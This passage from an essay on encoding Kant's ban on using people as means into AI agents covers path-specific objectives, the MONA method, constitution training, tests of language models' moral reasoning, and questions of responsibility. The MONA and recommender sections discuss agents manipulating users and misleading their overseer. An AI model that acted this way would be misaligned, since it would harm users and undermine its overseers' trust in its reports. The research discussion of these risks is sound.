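Even a well-chosen cut doesn't prevent harmful side effects. Suppose angry posts got 45 clicks from moderate users instead of 30. A recommender with a path-specific objective would then choose them over varied posts, which get 40, and its users would still become extreme. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raised the related problem that an agent may systematically influence a variable it has no incentive to control if that variable is statistically linked to its reward. *AI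 Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) likewise notes that some influence on what people want would usually count as an "accidental side-effect" rather than an incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate variables are "stable", meaning that harm is unlikely unless someone is trying to cause it. They think political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but their own simulation was not stable. They also say deciding what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical choice. Carroll and colleagues add that it may be unclear which variables and arrows correctly describe a training setup. In that case, designers might cut the wrong path.

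In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, including much later ones, so it can learn to manipulate someone now for a later gain. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead reward each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. They prove that such an agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, and the method doesn't prevent manipulation that brings an immediate reward. It may also stop an agent from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

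With language models, it can be hard to tell what reward a path should lead to. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested several recent models on six tasks and found that incentives built into the task, as in bargaining and committee decisions, affected the models' behaviour. In an inbox-sorting task, merely stating an incentive in the prompt did not. A designer who draws an arrow to a goal because the prompt mentions it may therefore be describing an incentive the model doesn't have.

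### Constitutions that forbid using people

Developers can also train language models on principles written in ordinary language, often called a constitution. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions. The deontological, or duty-based, one forbids using anyone "merely as a means to advance others' welfare" and states that people's bodies, labour and agency are inviolable without their consent. It also includes the doctrine of double effect. The other three are based on consequentialism, virtue ethics and the idea that an AI system should be subordinate to humans.

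The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without any safety training. They collected its answers to harmful requests and had a larger model criticize and revise them in line with each constitution. They then trained the small model on 500 of these revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. Some versions learned from many kinds of harmful request, others only from requests about harassment or only from those about illegal acts.

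The researchers measured safety with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. They also asked the models whether they would endorse various ethical statements, including 100 about deontology. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful and the percentage of deontology statements on which the model took the deontological side.

| Constitution | Harmful: mixed training | Harmful: harassment only | Harmful: illegal acts only | Deontological: mixed training | Deontological: harassment only | Deontological: illegal acts only |
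|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 63 | 96 | 94 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 13 | 32 | 56 |
| Virtue ethics | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 69 | 65 | 60 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 30 | 79 | 73 |

Before this training, the model gave harmful responses 92.1 per cent of the time and took the deontological side on 63 per cent of the statements. Even narrow training made it much safer, including on topics the researchers had removed from the training data. After deontological training on illegal acts alone, for instance, harmful responses to requests for misinformation fell from 90.7 to 15.2 per cent.

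Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that the models also acquired distinct ethical outlooks, but the evidence is mixed in the deontological case. Narrow training greatly increased agreement with deontology, but mixed training left that agreement at 63 per cent, although it reduced agreement with utilitarianism from 61 to 16 per cent. Narrow training on the subordinate constitution also increased agreement with deontology, even though that constitution is about serving humans. A model's agreement with statements about duty is therefore weak evidence that it has learned Kant's rule about means.

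The safety test doesn't settle the matter either, because the four constitutions mostly lead to the same refusals. When someone asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the revised answers under all four were refusals that differed only in their reasons. The deontological reason was that it is wrong to use people merely as means. One model trained on harassment gave the same reason when asked whether it should make as many people as possible happy. The model had clearly learned to use the phrase outside harassment, but the researchers didn't test whether it could tell a looped track from an ordinary one.

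Results from larger models are also mixed on how far such training generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments on older models from the AI company Anthropic. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the model's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

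Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible with the success of narrow training on Mistral, since a model that refuses familiar harmful requests has to generalize only a little to refuse a new kind. It would have to generalize much further to apply a rule about means during a long task. The audits also suggest that a model trained on hundreds of trolley problems might learn only to answer trolley problems.

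### Do language models track the distinction?

Two earlier tests directly examined the difference between a means and a side effect. In 2023, Nie and colleagues built MoCa from stories that psychologists had used to study causal and moral judgement. They found that newer language models agreed with people more often overall, but weighted factors such as whether a harm was a means differently from people. In 2024, Fränken and colleagues created OffTheRails by using a language model to turn causal diagrams into 400 test items. Human participants, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all judged harm less permissible and more intended when it was a necessary means than when it was a side effect.

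OffTheRails is good evidence that these models responded to the distinction in short stories. But a story about a harmful means may contain phrases such as "in order to", and a model could respond to the phrase without working out what caused what. The looped track is a harder test because a description of it doesn't need such phrases.

Several larger studies have since examined moral reasoning without isolating this distinction. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. They varied who would die and how many, but not whether anyone's death was a means to saving the others. They also sorted the models' reasons into 16 categories, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable, but none was about using people.

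The study found that models gave more deontological than consequentialist reasons when they reasoned before deciding, but more consequentialist reasons when they decided first and explained afterwards. An explanation that a model gives after refusing to use someone may therefore not show why it refused.

Models' judgements also change with details that leave the moral structure of a case the same. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, rewrote dilemmas about breaking a moral rule while keeping the available actions and main outcomes the same. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, others described suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with family members. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had usually followed the rules shifted about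 as much as the rest.

The answers of the 132 people in a smaller survey also shifted, by 12 points for family members, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for explicit benefits. Some of this sensitivity is defensible, since many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers. Spelling out a benefit that was already part of the story shouldn't affect a ban on using people, yet this change had the largest average effect on the models.

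*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts that are harder to defend. The researchers put short, irrelevant stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral choices. In ambiguous cases, these stories changed the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In clear cases, unpleasant stories made one small Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose the moral action. But compared with a neutral story, the largest drop for any model was only about 9 points, so much of the effect may come from adding any story at all. The study covered small models and GPT-4.1, and larger recent models may be less easily distracted.

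Researchers looking inside models haven't found a separate mechanism for moral judgement, let alone one for Kant's rule. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 227 pairs of short phrases that differed by only a few words. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, while others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence.

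The researchers located the attention heads, components that carry information between words, that most affected the models' moral answers. When the prompt contained the word "morally", these heads were just as important for other kinds of judgement. Without the word, they were slightly more important for the other kinds than for moral judgement. Other internal features that had seemed to represent morality responded mostly to the word "morally". The models could still tell the standards apart. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they agreed with human annotators 81 to 92 per cent of the time, giving the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen.

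A model could use one general mechanism for all its judgements and still represent whether a harm is a means, so these results don't rule out that it grasps Kant's distinction. Researchers could test for this with the same method, using pairs of stories that have the same deaths and rescues and differ only in the few words that determine whether the man's body stops the trolley.

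## What a formal rule leaves out of moral judgement and responsibility

An agent that could always tell a means from a side effect would still lack much of what Kant expected of a moral person. He wanted people to test the principles they act on, which takes judgement, and to freely hold themselves to the result. Critics doubt that a program running a causal test does any of this.

### Maxims and causal paths

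One objection is that a causal test examines the wrong thing:

1. Kant's law applies to maxims, and a maxim includes the agent's purpose.
2. A causal path shows what an act brings about, but not why the agent does it.
3. Two agents can bring about the same things in the same way on different maxims. One company may cut pollution out of duty and another for publicity.
4. So a test of causal paths does not apply Kant's law.

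Lindner and Bentzen's goal sets partly answer this. A fuller answer is to give the program the maxim itself and apply Kant's first formula, the Formula of Universal Law, which permits acting only on a maxim that one could will everyone to act on. Two researchers have done this, both using Korsgaard's reading of the formula. On her reading, a maxim fails if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it. On an older reading, a maxim fails if the act would become impossible. That explains why false promises are wrong, since promising would die out, but not why it is wrong for a mother to kill her crying children in order to sleep, since killing would still be possible. On Korsgaard's reading, the mother's maxim fails because she has to be alive to sleep, and if everyone acted on it, her own mother could have killed her as an infant.

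In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Lavanya Singh (2022) added the formula to Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks proofs. (The Singh who wrote about consent is someone else.) In this version, a maxim has a circumstance (such as being short of cash), an act (making a false promise to repay a loan) and a goal (getting easy money). Singh found that the formula led to inconsistency unless it excluded maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When eating breakfast, I will eat breakfast." The finished version passed all eight of Singh's tests of fidelity to Kantian philosophy, compared with two for a 1976 formalization by Moshe Kroy.

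Singh's program can distinguish lies from jokes. It relies on the assumption that if everyone uttered a particular falsehood, nobody would believe it. The liar's maxim would then stop working because a liar needs someone to believe the falsehood, but the joker's maxim would still work because a joker only wants to amuse people.

### Karli's promise, murder and surgery

Taylor Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* uses maxims that consist of only an act and a purpose. The program turns a maxim into a universal law by replacing the names in it with "everyone" or "someone". It then checks whether a contradiction follows from assuming that the agent wills a world where this law holds and also wills to act on her maxim there.

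Karli plans to get money for travel by falsely promising Jan that she will repay it. The program has three background facts:

1. Someone else also wants money for travel.
2. A promise to repay gets a person money only if the lender believes it.
3. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The universal law is that everyone who wants money for travel makes a false promise to someone. Somebody therefore makes such a promise (by the first fact), so lenders believe no promises (by the third), and Karli's promise won't get her the money (by the second). But in acting on her maxim, she treats her promise as a way to get the money. She therefore wills a contradiction, and the program forbids the promise.

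The third fact is much too strong, because it implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's own false promise would be enough to do that, so the program could derive the contradiction without supposing that anyone else acts as she does. The proof therefore doesn't need Kant's universalization. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and says that a better version would need words like "few" and "most". But without the third fact, the program would find no contradiction and would permit the promise.

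In the murder case, Karli kills a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely. If everyone did this, someone else who wanted the job would kill Karli, so murder would not give her a secure job. This argument depends on her wanting security. If she wanted only her rival's death and didn't mind dying afterwards, the universal law would not defeat her purpose. Lindner and Bentzen's test easily forbids that killing, because the goal harms the victim.

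In Olson's example, a surgeon cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life. A simple rule against harm would forbid the operation, but the maxim passes because cutting would still save lives if every surgeon did it for this purpose. This is an advantage of including the purpose in the maxim. However, cutting into an *unwilling* patient to save their life would work just as well if everyone did it, unless people began to avoid hospitals, so the verdict here depends on the purpose and not on the patient's consent.

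### When "causes" means little more than "if, then"

In Olson's logic, the only rule for what follows from a causal claim is that if an act causes a result and someone performs the act, the result occurs. Olson offers this only as a working definition, weaker than Halpern's. It doesn't require the act to make a difference to the result. If Karli's aunt is going to give her the money anyway, the program can't use this rule to reject the claim that her promise causes her to have it, although the claim fails the but-for test.

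The logic also allows only acts and omissions to be causes. A programmer can state that pulling the lever saves the five people, but not that the man's body saves them by stopping the trolley. The maxim is "I will pull the lever to save the five" on both the ordinary track and the loop, so the verdict must be the same. These tests of maxims therefore ignore the causal path, which shows whether the agent is using the man, much as causal tests face the objection that they ignore maxims. Olson plans to explore Halpern's causal models in later work.

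Kant presented his formulas as versions of one law, but the programs based on them give different verdicts on simple cases. Bob's gift of flowers to one friend to please another passes the universal law test, because the flowers would presumably still please people if everyone did this, but Lindner and Bentzen's rule forbids it. The taxi ride may fail both tests. If everyone who wanted to reach a station took a taxi, there might not be enough taxis, and a programmer who added that shortage to the model would make an ordinary ride impermissible under the universal law test.

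### Who words the maxim?

Small changes in wording can reverse the verdict of a universal law test. Singh discusses the first three cases below. The last comes from *Kantian Deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025). In 2024, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to find and test the maxim of a man named Harry who had baked bread in an inefficient oven.

| Act | Wording said to fail | Wording said to pass |
|---|---|---|
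| Lying to a murderer about where his victim is | lie to murderers to protect their victims | lie to a liar |
| John Doe lying for money | lie when I need easy money | lie for easy money when my name is John Doe |
| A man marrying a man | marry a man when I am a man | marry a man when I love him |
| Harry baking bread | use an inefficient oven although it wastes energy | use it this once, while working towards a sustainable solution |

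The new wording in the first case is Korsgaard's. She argues that a murderer who comes to the door has to hide his intentions, so anyone who lies to him is lying to a liar. If he announced his plan, she thinks, the right response would be to refuse to answer. Singh's program also permits the lie, but according to a comment in the code, the assumptions about belief were too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof doesn't use them. The program permits the lie because it has no grounds for forbidding it, which is weaker support than Korsgaard's argument gives.

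John Doe's wording is plainly a cheat, since it passes only because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy trust. Singh says that ruling it out requires a definition of which circumstances are morally relevant, and leaves that definition to future work. Olson drops circumstances from maxims to prevent this kind of tailoring, but the program then has no separate place for a relevant circumstance, such as the fact that someone made a promise under threat. Someone must also choose how to word the act and the purpose, and Olson gives the example of murder described as destroying cells.

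A Kantian can reply that a maxim is the principle the agent really acts on, not just any description that fits the act. John Doe would lie whatever his name was, so his name is not part of his maxim. Engineers could check this in an artificial agent by intervening to change only its name and seeing whether it still lies. This would expose a description that wrongly included the name, but if the agent really were programmed to lie only under that name, someone would still have to judge that a name does not excuse lying.

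The agent also has to choose how to describe its action. In Singh's example, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Its maxim could be to bomb a factory to end the war soon, or to bomb a factory *next to a hospital* to end the war soon. Singh calls translating real situations into maxims an open problem.

### Judgement before the rule

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks this problem affects Kant's ethics in general. Dancy is a particularist, which means that he doubts that fixed principles can capture what matters in every case. Sanwoolu gives his example:

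1. If you cause someone pain, you do something wrong.
2. If the pain is a legal punishment for a recognized offence, you do not.
3. If it is a legal punishment but the court convicted the person unjustly, you do.

Each added fact reverses the verdict. Kant's formula tests a maxim that has already been written, but does not specify which of these facts the maxim should include. A rule for choosing the facts would also need interpreting. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) concludes that there may be no final set of rules that can guarantee that a machine interprets its instructions in line with our wider values.

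Barbara Herman replies that moral education teaches people "rules of moral salience", which draw attention to features such as pain or deceit without settling what to do about them. Herman grounds these rules in the moral law, but Sanwoolu finds little basis for this in Kant's texts. Sanwoolu turns instead to what Kant says about practical judgement, the ability to connect general rules with particular cases. Suppose you promised Toby $5,000 under duress. You start from the maxim of always keeping promises, notice the duress, and revise the maxim to allow breaking promises that someone forced you to make. You then test the revised maxim, and it passes.

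Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems lack practical judgement but argues that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a functional equivalent. A transformer uses the surrounding words to interpret "lies" differently in "speak no lies" and "he lies down". Sanwoolu thinks it could similarly use the details of a situation to form a suitable maxim.

This analogy is weak because the facts of Harry's baking don't settle which maxim he acted on, whereas the sentence around "lies" does settle what the word means. Gemini first condemned Harry for wasting resources. When asked for other maxims, it suggested that he might have been unable to afford a better oven, and said that this maxim could pass or fail depending on how it was framed. Good judgement includes knowing that poverty might matter and knowing when to ask about it before condemning someone. Sanwoolu calls Gemini's answers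 a simulation of moral sensitivity and notes that they focused on consequences. Newer models may be better at finding relevant facts, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint, so giving a model more maxims doesn't help it decide which to use.

Sanwoolu also suggests training a system on the behaviour of people who reason as Kant recommends, so that it infers what they value. But different maxims can produce the same behaviour. A system that only observed Kant's self-interested shopkeeper charging fair prices couldn't distinguish him from an honest one. The training data would need to include people's reasons, and someone would have to judge which reasons were good.

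Dancy's objection also applies to causal models. Suppose officials punish a man to deter others. His pain deters them and no goal benefits him, so Lindner and Bentzen's rule under Reading 1 forbids the punishment. If the goal is instead to reform him, and the modeller lists reform as good for him, the rule permits it. Both verdicts hold whether he is guilty or innocent, and adding a variable for guilt would not change them, because the rule depends only on causes, goals and who is affected. A modeller who thinks guilt matters has to reflect that in the goals or the effects, or change the rule.

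Much of the judgement therefore moves from the moment of action to the writing of the model. This can still be an improvement, because people can inspect a written model before anyone gets hurt and can require the agent to treat similar cases alike. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules and decision procedures, because judgement adapts to new situations. It acknowledges that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate, and it favours firm rules where errors are very costly, where individual judgement may not be robust, or where people could exploit the lack of a fixed commitment. A ban on taking organs from unwilling patients meets all three conditions. The question of whether Bob's flowers use Alice meets none of them well, so a formal test adds little to it.

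### Can a program be responsible?

The third objection concerns the word "responsibility". Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, the capacity to act on commitments that one can answer for.
2. Such agency requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to regard one's acts as one's own.
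3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Systems based on transformers have neither the thoughts nor the ability.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A person who deliberately deceives a friend is responsible for the lie because they can defend or disown it, whereas a person who knocks someone over during an epileptic seizure is not responsible. Keshet illustrates what it is for a thought to mean something to the agent by comparing a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer is only malfunctioning, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet likens language models to the thermometer. A model may give different answers to the same question because it selects words partly at random, but this random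 variation does not amount to choosing an answer.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains that some philosophers think a system with a sufficiently complex functional organization could be a moral agent. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists define mental states by their causal roles inside a system, not only by its inputs and outputs. Against that stronger view, Keshet mostly repeats that functional organization is not enough. Keshet also describes training as predicting the next word without sampling, which leaves out reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for answers it has generated. Reinforcement learning doesn't show that models have commitments, but a description of next-word prediction can't settle whether they do.

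*Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021) gives a different argument, based on freedom. A moral act must be freely chosen and done from duty, while a machine follows its programmer's commands and cannot do otherwise. At best its acts conform to duty, like those of Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because it is good for business. Manna and Nath add that encoding the categorical imperative turns it into a hypothetical one, a rule for reaching some goal. This second claim is doubtful, because a programmer can write "never do this" without attaching a goal, though on Kant's view the program would still lack the right reason for obeying.

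Even if machines can't do otherwise, that doesn't settle whether they can be morally responsible. Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), cite Frankfurt's case, in which Jones seems responsible for killing Smith although Black would have made him do it anyway. They base their argument against robot moral agency on autonomy instead. For Kant, moral agents make the moral law binding on themselves. Benossi and Bernecker argue that a robot's rules come from what Kant called "an alien hand", even if the robot learned them from experience. Human moral agents also need feelings such as conscience and self-respect, through which the law affects them. But people get their first moral rules from others too, so the origin of a rule can't be the whole difference. Benossi and Bernecker must add that people can come to endorse a rule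 as their own and robots cannot. They find it hard to see how a robot could, but don't prove it impossible.

Sanwoolu replies that even if the sceptics are right, an agent can conform to a moral rule without being a moral agent. A young child may always tell the truth because a parent forbids lying. A sniffer dog that misses a package has failed at its task, with serious results, but nobody thinks the dog acted immorally. In the same way, people can hold a program to Kant's rule without praising or blaming it. This reply is convincing for outward acts. A robot that takes organs from an unwilling patient does what the rule forbids, whatever goes on inside it. The reply is less convincing for Kleingeld's condition that an agent must respect consent as a matter of moral principle. A program without principles cannot meet that condition, even if it always stops when someone refuses.

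Beckers requires less, since his definition counts a program that runs correctly as having enough control. He calls responsibility in this sense weaker than blame or praise and sets aside other kinds, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on a ship. He and Keshet can therefore both be right. Even a thermostat with a suitable model of the house could be responsible in Beckers's sense if it caused a harm and, by its own estimates, had a better option for avoiding it.

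The measure is still useful to engineers. If a robot injures someone and is responsible in this sense, another option was better by its own estimates, so engineers should examine how it weighs its options. If it is not responsible because its model left out the danger, they should ask who built the model.

### The people who build and deploy the agent

The people who deploy a program have maxims even if the program has none. An executive's maxim might be to show users angry posts to get more clicks, and Kant's rule applies directly to that maxim. Benossi and Bernecker argue that Kantian duties limit what people may do with robots even if robots have no moral standing. They consider an army that sends autonomous robots to kill so that its soldiers avoid the trauma of killing. In their view, this disregards the dignity of the people killed, however well the robots follow their instructions.

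Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and Manna and Nath likewise want people to answer for what these machines do. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether machines can be moral agents. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, if a designer's decision and a robot's decision were each necessary for a harm, both have a degree of responsibility of 1, so the robot's responsibility doesn't reduce the designer's.

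California's civil law includes a similar idea. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not make these defendants automatically liable, and they may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault.

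A company could try to use a passed ethical test as evidence of this kind. Suppose its delivery robot takes a short cut and hits a child whom its model did not include. The company can't blame the robot's autonomy, but it could produce a log showing that the robot checked its plan and found that the plan used nobody as a means. The log would prove very little about foreseeability. As with the doctor who had not read the literature, we can ask what a careful company would have known, and it would have expected children near a road. Even if the model had included the child, the robot would have passed under Reading 1 if the harm was recorded under the collision, because hitting the child did not help it make the delivery.

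The log might even count against the company, by showing that the company had a way to check for harm to bystanders but chose a test that ignores side effects. The log could also lead an investigator to the wrong person, for example if a hospital had changed the robot's goals after buying it. Developers could reduce that risk by recording who chose each variable, goal and effect, and when.
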